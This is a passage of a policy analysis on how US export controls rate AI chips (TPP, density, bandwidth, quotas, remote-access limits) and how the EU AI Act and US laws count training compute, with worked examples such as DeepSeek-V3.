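Other models made for China fell just under different limits. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, and the RTX 4090D, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 4,700.

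What made the H20 valuable was its memory. It could move 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. The roofline model shows what this means for a language model with 8-bit weights, which takes two operations per byte for each user. (The table again leaves out stored conversation data.)

| Job | Operations per byte | H100 limit (trillion per second) | H20 limit (trillion per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
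| Text generation, 1 user | 2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Text generation, 20 users | 40 | 134 | 160 |
| Text generation, 100 users | 200 | 670 | 296 |
| Training | 1,000 | 1,979 | 296 |

When serving fewer than about 44 users at a time, the H20 generates text at least as fast as the H100, although its TPP is 15% as high. It trains models less than a sixth as fast. If the 2023 limits were meant to slow the training of large models, they worked, but they did little to restrict running those models.

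### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

In December 2024 the bureau set a limit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips use, with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The limit exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could still buy HBM inside an H20 chip, but not separately.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its link speed. Nvidia estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion. The new limits came in letters to individual companies, and the published regulation didn't change. Intel told its Chinese customers what they were. A chip needed a licence if it reached any one of these figures:

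- 1,400 GB/s to and from DRAM, the type of memory that serves as a chip's main memory
- 1,100 GB/s over its other connections
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. That summer the US government agreed to license the H20 after all, in return for 15% of the revenue.

TPP and memory bandwidth correspond to the two parts of the roofline, so together they describe a chip much better than either does alone. However, the memory test counts only DRAM bandwidth, and some chips keep a model's weights in small, fast memories on the processor itself. The first chip from the American company Groq can move 80,000 GB/s this way, but its DRAM bandwidth is zero because it has no DRAM attached. It would still need a licence because its TPP is about 6,000, but a slower chip of the same type could pass both tests and still generate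 text quickly.

### Multiplying by bit length

A limit in plain operations per second would depend on precision. The A100 does 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits, so its rating could vary by a factor of four. TPP multiplies the number of trillions by the bit length, which gives 4,992 in all three cases. Manufacturers therefore can't lower the rating by leaving out one of these modes, and a single limit can cover both chips that work mainly in 16 bits and chips that work mainly in 8. The MTOPS formula also adjusted for bit length, but it counted a 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit one, while TPP counts it as a quarter.

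On chips whose speed doesn't double when the bit length halves, the results differ:

| Chip | Peak × 16 at 16 bits | Peak × 8 at 8 bits | Peak × 4 at 4 bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| TPU v4 | 4,400 | 2,200 | – | 4,400 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

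The GPU in the GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so its TPP is 50% higher than it would be if calculated from its 8-bit or 16-bit speed. A developer who trains in 16 bits gets no benefit from the difference. Rubin's TPP is 2.2 times the value calculated from its 16-bit speed.

None of this matters for the limit of 4,800, which all the recent chips exceed many times over, but it could matter for a chip designed to come in under a higher limit. For example, half of a GB300 would have a TPP of 30,000. If the manufacturer slowed its 4-bit mode to twice the 8-bit rate, the TPP would fall to 20,000, but the chip would be just as fast at 8 and 16 bits.

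The bit length can be uncertain, because Nvidia's 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per number when shared scaling factors are counted. The definition refers to the inputs of the multiplication, which suggests that the right figure is 4. Using 4.5 would raise the GB300's TPP from 60,000 to 67,500.

### Which area counts

Performance density has a similar problem, because it depends on what counts as part of the chip. The rule counts logic dies with non-planar (raised) transistors, which manufacturers generally use at 16 nanometres and below. At a briefing in November 2023, Commerce Department official Thea Rozman Kendler had to clarify that caches on those dies count but separate memory stacks do not.

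Suppose a chip has a TPP of 2,000 and consists of two 400 mm² dies, one for arithmetic and one for data transfers. If both use non-planar transistors, the density is 2,000 ÷ 800 = 2.5, and the exporter doesn't have to do anything. If the manufacturer makes the data-transfer die with an older, planar process, the chip runs at the same speed, but that die's area no longer counts. The density becomes 2,000 ÷ 400 = 5.0, and the exporter has to notify the bureau.

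Extra silicon can also bring a much faster chip below the limits. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 spread over four 800 mm² dies has a density of 1.47, which is below every density limit in 3A090. The chip is therefore free to export, although its TPP is almost twice that of the H20. Four dies of that size are expensive, which probably deters most manufacturers, but a buyer with no other source might pay the extra cost.

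A chip's die area is harder for outsiders to check than its speed. After the 2023 rule, CSET looked for the figures for more than 100 chips and could not find a die area for some of them.

Chip factories have even less information, because they receive design files and have no technology for working out TPP or density from them. A die can also have a higher TPP in the factory than in the finished product, since part of it may fail testing or be switched off before sale. The 2023 rule gave factories a cruder warning sign by requiring them to investigate further when a design has both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

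### CPUs above the limits

CSET later extended its review to more than 900 AI chip products and found that the limits had begun to cover some CPUs. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip, which CSET groups with the CPUs, appeared to need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon CPUs for data centres appeared to need the notice. The bureau probably never intended to cover CPUs, because its list of the chip types it meant to control included GPUs and TPUs but not CPUs.

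CPUs crossed the limits because designers had added small matrix units to their cores, partly to avoid moving data between a CPU and a separate AI chip. Moving that data can delay a chatbot's answers.

Manufacturers rarely publish the speed figure that TPP requires for CPUs, so CSET calculated it with the peak formula. The result depends on which clock speed one uses, and the bureau had given no guidance. The 8-bit peak of Intel's Xeon 6980P shows how much this can matter:

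- At its base clock of 2 GHz: 524 trillion operations per second, so TPP = 4,194
- At 3.2 GHz, its top speed with all cores active: 839 trillion per second, so TPP = 6,711

The first figure is below the 4,800 limit, and the second is well above it. CSET used the higher, all-core speed where a manufacturer published one. This choice fits a rule based on theoretical maximums, although a CPU may not sustain that speed while its matrix units are busy.

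CSET expected American companies to respond by disabling the matrix units in CPUs for China. That would lower the 6980P's TPP at 3.2 GHz to about 840, but the chip would remain an excellent general-purpose processor, which suggests that TPP reflects the matrix units more than the rest of the CPU. CSET also pointed out that few CPUs use high-bandwidth memory, so the warning sign for chip factories would usually not apply to them.

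### TPP as a quota

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The rule used TPP in a new way, to add up the performance of many chips.

The smallest quota covered modest purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed a buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, unless the buyer was located or headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo. The total covered shipments from all exporters, and buyers with the same parent company shared one quota. A buyer had to certify that it had not reached the limit and email the bureau once it had. Exporters also had to notify the bureau before a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

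Larger purchases counted towards national allocations. Most countries outside a group of close allies could each receive 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or twice as much if they signed an agreement with the United States. Approved data-centre companies had separate allowances. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of approval, one for building in specified places and one that let companies from the United States and certain allies build almost anywhere. The allowance for the first kind rose to about 5,064 million TPP per country by the end of 2027. The allowance for the second was a share of the company's own computing power, capped at 7% in any one country outside the close allies.

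The table converts the two basic quotas into chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in 26.9 million TPP | Chips in 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,699 | 49,899 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 747 | 21,944 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 448 | 13,166 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 192 | 5,642 |

Every unit counts towards a quota, as it does with a tax, so errors in TPP matter. At 8 bits, 1,699 H100s and 192 Rubins have the same combined peak, but at 16 bits the Rubins' combined peak is less than half that of the H100s. A country that bought Rubins for 16-bit work would have received far less useful computing from its allocation than one that bought H100s.

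The yearly total also left out slower chips, because it included only those that met the limits in 3A090.a. For example, 10,000 H20s would have added nothing to it, although together they have a TPP of almost 24 million and far more memory bandwidth than 1,699 H100s.

As chips improve, a fixed quota of 790 million TPP becomes a smaller part of the world's computing power. The percentage limits avoided this weakness because 7% of a company's total grows with the company. But to check a percentage, an official would have needed a list of everything the company owned.

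These quotas never applied in practice because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance that the bureau issued in May 2026 to clear up some of the resulting confusion. Exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the chips were going, because that requirement dated from 2023.

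On 19 November 2026 the bureau formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It withdrew several licence exceptions and kept one for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and TPP as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 GB/s. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for 25% of the proceeds.

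A rule of 15 January 2026 put this into effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule's two limits are a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth (the combined bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM) below 6,500 GB/s. Officials judge each application on its merits if the chip is below both limits, and presume denial if it is above either.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits |
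|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X's TPP is within 0.4% of the limit, so officials appear to have based the limit on an existing chip. Under earlier limits, manufacturers had designed new chips to comply. In April 2025 the government had stopped sales of the H20 because of its bandwidth, but nine months later it was willing to consider sales of a chip with 20% more bandwidth and 6.7 times the TPP.

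The 25% comes from the tariff on advanced chips, which took effect at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The tariff uses the same two measures but applies only within two narrow ranges. The first, a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, covers the H200. The second, a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s, covers the MI325X. A chip with a TPP of 19,000 could therefore be eligible for export to China but fall outside the tariff.

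Applicants must also meet conditions that earlier rules lacked. They must certify that the chip is below the limits and supply supporting data (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must test the specifications, so officials no longer rely only on the manufacturer's data sheet. Applicants must also state how many units they have shipped in the United States, and exports of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales.

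The sales condition limits exports to half of a chip's American sales, so designing a slower chip only for China is pointless because none could be exported. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* concludes that the rule shuts out such chips and also hurts smaller manufacturers, which have fewer American sales to count. The condition is a more effective response to the A800 and the H20 than another technical limit would have been, because a manufacturer can fairly easily remove links or arithmetic capacity from a chip but can't easily persuade American customers to buy the result.

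### Remote access and "significant" computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau decided that providing computing over a network was not an export. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014.

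The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the parties know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It gave data centres that already did so 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

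"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 757 H100s, 333 B200s, 200 GB300s or 85 Rubins. In September 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) reported on a contract between the data-centre company Nscale and a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Two thousand B200s have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the new limit.

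ByteDance might not need a licence for all of that. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that a user sees, because the bureau considers them less dangerous. The exemption depends on what the software does, which TPP cannot measure. A data centre could quickly switch a chip from recommendations to training a language model, and Morrison Foerster notes that such a change can restore the licence requirement.

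TPP is also a rate, so the limit does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Twelve million TPP corresponds to a 16-bit peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a customer just under the limit could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A customer who rented just over the limit for a day would perform only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, but their supplier would need a licence.

The hardest question is which chips to add together. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, meaning ones that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Officials faced the same problem with clusters in 2006, but it now involves whole buildings. If a company rents 700 H100s in each of two data centres, each provides about 11 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the two are linked, their combined total of about 22 million TPP counts, and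 the requirement applies.

How to count several customers is less clear. Wiley's alert refers to computing power for "an entity", and Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies". Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would have 4.7 million TPP apiece but 14 million together. Morrison Foerster identifies how to add up computing power as a point for companies to raise with the bureau, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

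## Counting the operations in a training run, 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the US government on any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold applied to the operations used to train a model, whichever chips performed them, whereas export rules rate a chip before anyone uses it.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the approach survived. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call computing the common first test for deciding which models need closer oversight. The main laws and bills compare as follows:

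| Law or bill | Limit (operations) | Computing that the text includes |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not specified |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" |
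| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Same as California |
| H.R. 8094 (2026, pending) | 10²⁶ | Similar to California, but only computing that the company itself used |

The law presumes that a model above the EU limit poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, a law similar to California's and New York's.

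New York's RAISE Act originally had a more complicated test, which combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with $100 million of spending on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The act also covered smaller models if a developer spent at least $5 million on distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In the New York State Senate's text, the amended act defines a frontier model using only the operation count.

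H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would use the operation count as one of several criteria. It would also cover companies whose models have more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or perform well at tasks that could threaten security or public health.

### What counts as an operation

The EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a number without calculating anything. Read literally, the definition counts every copy a chip makes of a floating-point number, but developers leave these copies out when they count FLOP. The definition excludes whole-number arithmetic. If a developer found a way to train a large model entirely in 8-bit whole numbers, the model's official total could be close to zero.

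The American texts avoid this second problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes the phrase from an early version of SB 53, and the New York act, H.R. 8094 and the 2023 order use it too. However, these texts don't define an operation. A computer also uses integer operations to track memory addresses and count repetitions, and a literal count would include them.

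None of the definitions states whether a multiply-accumulate is one operation or two. A model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it counts as two would have 8 × 10²⁴ if it counts as one, which is below the EU limit. In practice, people count it as two, as chip makers do. *Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's database of AI models, uses this count to match the way manufacturers report chip speeds.

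Executive Order 14110 had a more serious gap. It also required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI", but it didn't specify a precision. The number of chips needed to reach the limit therefore depended on which peak a company used:

| Chip | Chips at the 16-bit peak | Chips at the 8-bit peak | Chips at the 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
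| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | – |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

The GB300 and Rubin went on sale after the order had ended. If the order had remained in force, the owner of 10,000 Rubins could have argued either that the cluster was at 40% of the limit or that it was well above the limit.

### The two counting methods

Developers needed practical instructions for counting operations before the EU duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for calculating the total in FLOP. Developers can use either of these or a different method.

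One method starts from the model. In training, a language model reads a token, makes a prediction and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, which is two operations. Working backwards to find the adjustments takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

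For example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. Attention adds little to the count when texts are short compared with the size of the model. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compares counts with and without attention for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation that includes attention.

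The European Commission's guidelines seem to misstate when the formula is reliable. They allow it when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. By that test, a model with a billion parameters would pass even with inputs of several billion tokens. The 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite uses the model's width instead of its parameter count. Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. With a typical width of about 2,000, the formula becomes unreliable for inputs above roughly 24,000 tokens.

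The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak performance × utilisation

The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100s. It assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation:

200,000 × 3,600 × 300 trillion × 0.5 = about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

If the developer uses several types of chip, it averages their peaks, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during training, it calculates each period separately and adds the results.

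The assumed utilisation can greatly change the estimate. Another of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 GPU-hours to train. At 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission doesn't name the model, but the hours match those that Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B. Meta says that model has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, and calculating from those figures gives only about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Either the chips ran at about 5% of their peak or the hours include other work. The two estimates fall on either side of 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as its guide to whether a language model is "general-purpose" at all.

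### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 language model contains almost everything that both methods require. The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model, so each token uses 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. The main training phase covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s.

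From the model, the calculation is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 18 times as much and far above the EU limit. The European Commission describes its formula as one for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter, but doesn't provide a version for mixtures of experts. Erben and colleagues provide one that counts only the active parameters.

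The hardware-based calculation starts by multiplying 2.664 million chip-hours by 3,600, which gives 9.59 billion chip-seconds. The H800's peak, like the H100's, is 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in 8 bits and kept some sensitive steps at higher precision, so either peak is defensible.

- With the 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The count from the model is 35% of that.
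- With the 8-bit peak, they could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The count from the model is 17% of that.

Stated utilisation halves when the 8-bit peak replaces the 16-bit one, although the chips did exactly the same work. The total stays the same as long as the peak and the utilisation belong together. It goes wrong when someone combines a peak from one source with a utilisation from another:

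| Utilisation | Total with the 16-bit peak (FLOP) | Total with the 8-bit peak (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 35% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 50%, as in the Commission's examples | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last figure is only 5% below the EU limit and almost three times the count from the model.

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's engineers later reported measured speeds of 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 432 trillion counting the whole attention calculation, including the half that the model doesn't need. They divided these speeds by the 16-bit peak to get utilisation of 39% and 44%. Multiplying the speeds by the chip-seconds gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These totals are 12% and 26% above the simple formula's result, partly because the formula leaves out attention.

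### Counting all precisions alike

The European Commission wants developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, and the American definitions make no distinction either. A 4-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 64-bit one, whereas TPP, the measure used in export controls, multiplies each chip's speed by the bit length of the operation.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on GB300s, which are six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 bits. The table assumes 30% utilisation in every case, which is a high estimate for the 4-bit runs.

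| | 16 bits | 4 bits, same number of operations | 4 bits, same chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.96 million | 0.49 million | 2.96 million |
| Operations (FLOP) | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations × bit length | 1.28 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.92 × 10²⁶ |
| Above the EU limit | No | No | Yes |

Running a fixed training job at lower precision cuts chip time by five-sixths but doesn't change the number of operations counted toward the legal limit. If the developer instead keeps the same chips busy for the same time, the count grows sixfold and exceeds the limit.

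Counting every operation equally, whatever its bit length, is the better choice for a law about models. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained in 16. If the law multiplied operations by bit length, as TPP does, a developer could cut its official total to a quarter by moving from 16 bits to 4. The model might lose little quality, but their comparison doesn't establish this for 4 bits.

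The same study makes one exception to equal counting, for BitNet, an experimental design in which each parameter takes up about one bit and additions replace most multiplications. The researchers suggest that the usual factor of 6 could fall to as little as 0.16, because BitNet's arithmetic uses about a thirty-eighth of the energy. But using less energy doesn't mean doing fewer operations. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, a factor of 6 gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a factor of 0.16 gives 9.6 × 10²³. The lower factor would put the model well below the EU limit only because its operations use less energy.

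The two kinds of law can also treat the same cluster differently. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of B200s just under the US remote-access limit of 12 million TPP would perform fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP in a year of 16-bit work, but would pass that total in a little over three months of 4-bit work.

### What the total includes

A developer also has to decide which work to count towards a model's total. Recital 111, in the AI Act's introductory text, lists pre-training (the long first phase on a large dataset), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later training for particular tasks or behaviour). The European Commission adds a general rule that developers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues prefer a narrower rule, which mainly counts work that directly updates the model's parameters but also includes work useful only for that model.

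| Computing | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Leave out | Leave out |
| Merging several models into one | Count the training of all of them | Count any shared training once, then add the rest |
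| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a separate "teacher" or reward model | Leave out | Leave out, unless the models train each other |

Synthetic data can add a lot to the total. In the Commission's example, a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generation takes 100 × 2 = 200 units and training takes 10 × 6 = 60. The full count is therefore 260 units, more than four times the 60 given by the formula for training tokens.

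In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and learns from the results, and the trying can take far more computation than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the operations. Erben and colleagues would also count the games, because the positions were useful mainly to the version of the program that had produced them.

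Some late training steps use too little compute to noticeably change a model's total. The same study examines a step that taught a version of Llama 3.1 405B which of two answers people would prefer. That step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model, but it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

Developers could use the exclusions to stay under a threshold. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer that uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate data can exclude that compute by publishing the data, though this should be discouraged by the help it gives competitors. Distillation is more attractive, because a developer can train a large private model, use it to teach a smaller one, and leave the large model's training out of the smaller one's total. The compute used to generate private examples with the large model still counts, but it may be a small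 part of the compute involved. New York's original $5 million rule for distillation addressed this directly, but the amended definition doesn't.

Suppose a developer merges ten separately trained models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into a mixture of experts. The Commission's rule on existing parameters gives a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, which gives 10²⁵. They argue that merging mostly brings together existing abilities, but they admit that developers could use their rule to hide computing. The Commission's rule is safer for a legal limit, though it may overstate what the merged model can do.

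To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, excludes these recalculations from the count in its guidance, *Measuring Training Compute*, and so does the European Commission. Recalculating everything adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so a monitoring tool that records all the chip's arithmetic could overstate the total by a third.

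The American definitions settle few of these cases because they mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, merged models or failed runs. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification" and defines the new term. But the definition covers changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its parameters. Releasing parameters requires no training, so the definition helps little in counting operations.

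### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained. In the EU, a company that does this becomes legally responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission set the limit as a fraction of the original compute because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the limit.

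If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model is above the systemic-risk line, and a third of 10²³ if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. The second figure can be far below a third of the true total. For an original model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the total is 3 × 10²⁴, but a company that couldn't find or estimate the total would have a limit of 3.3 × 10²², about 90 times lower.

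The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap near the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company trains that model for another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is then 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so the company doesn't become responsible for the modified model. The original developer didn't do the extra training and may not know about it. Erben and colleagues would count the original and later training together in such cases, even when different companies did them.

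If the original developer trains a model further, it has to add those operations to the model's total, because the European Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. A model that starts at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and receives 2 × 10²⁴ of new training each year would cross the limit in its second year. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the limit.

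According to the text from the New York State Senate, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to reach 10²⁶ operations. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model therefore falls outside the definition.

### How far the estimates differ

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true total for a reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the limit at the upper end. Developers must document their assumptions. Those that notify the Commission must give the total to two significant figures, which suggests more precision than a 30% margin allows.

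The two methods often disagree by more than that. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both calculations, in which the results differed by a factor of about 1.4. Earlier work found a difference of at most about a factor of 2. For Llama 3.1 405B, a fairly typical case, Meta's published total of about 31 million H100-hours, at 38% to 43% utilisation, gives between 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10% to 24% above the simple count from the model.

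For most models, these differences have no legal effect. Every estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU limit and below the US limit, and all the consistent estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are below both. The errors that could change the result, such as using the wrong peak performance figure or counting inactive parameters, are larger, more basic and easier for an official to find.

Experts disagree about which method is better. Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it can, because an outsider usually has to guess the utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum also considers that method more precise but accepts both. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their model's design. Developers know their own utilisation, so Epoch AI's objection matters less when they write the report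 themselves. But the hardware method can't separate out work that shares the same chips, so a developer that has to exclude evaluations and failed experiments needs separate records for them.

The same researchers also suggest calculating both totals and taking their harmonic mean, a kind of average that is closer to the lower number. Suppose the two methods give 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10²⁴, just below the EU limit, while the ordinary average is 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above it. A regulator that wants to avoid missing models would do better to use the higher estimate and let the developer explain it.

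The proposed test for false reports is also loose. A gap of more than ten times between the two methods' totals would count as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. Honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of 2, so a gap of, say, four times should already lead to questions. Officials could also compare both totals with a third estimate based on the electricity used in training.

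### What cloud companies can see

Officials could also check a developer's total against a cloud company's records. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that cloud companies identify customers who use very large amounts of computing and report the risky ones to the government. They argue that the companies already have the data, because they can convert the chip-hours they bill for into operations.

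If the utilisation is unknown, chip-hours give only a maximum for the number of operations, and that maximum depends on the precision. For DeepSeek-V3, the maximum at the 16-bit peak is 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would prove that the training stayed below the EU limit. At the 8-bit peak it is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU limit and so would not show whether the training exceeded it.

According to Erben and colleagues, cloud companies know not only a customer's bill but also how many chips the customer has, how fast the connections between them are and how much data passes over them. The use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks is a strong sign of a large training run. But the amount of computing can be estimated only roughly from data traffic, and current tools can't measure how much of a chip each program uses when several share it.

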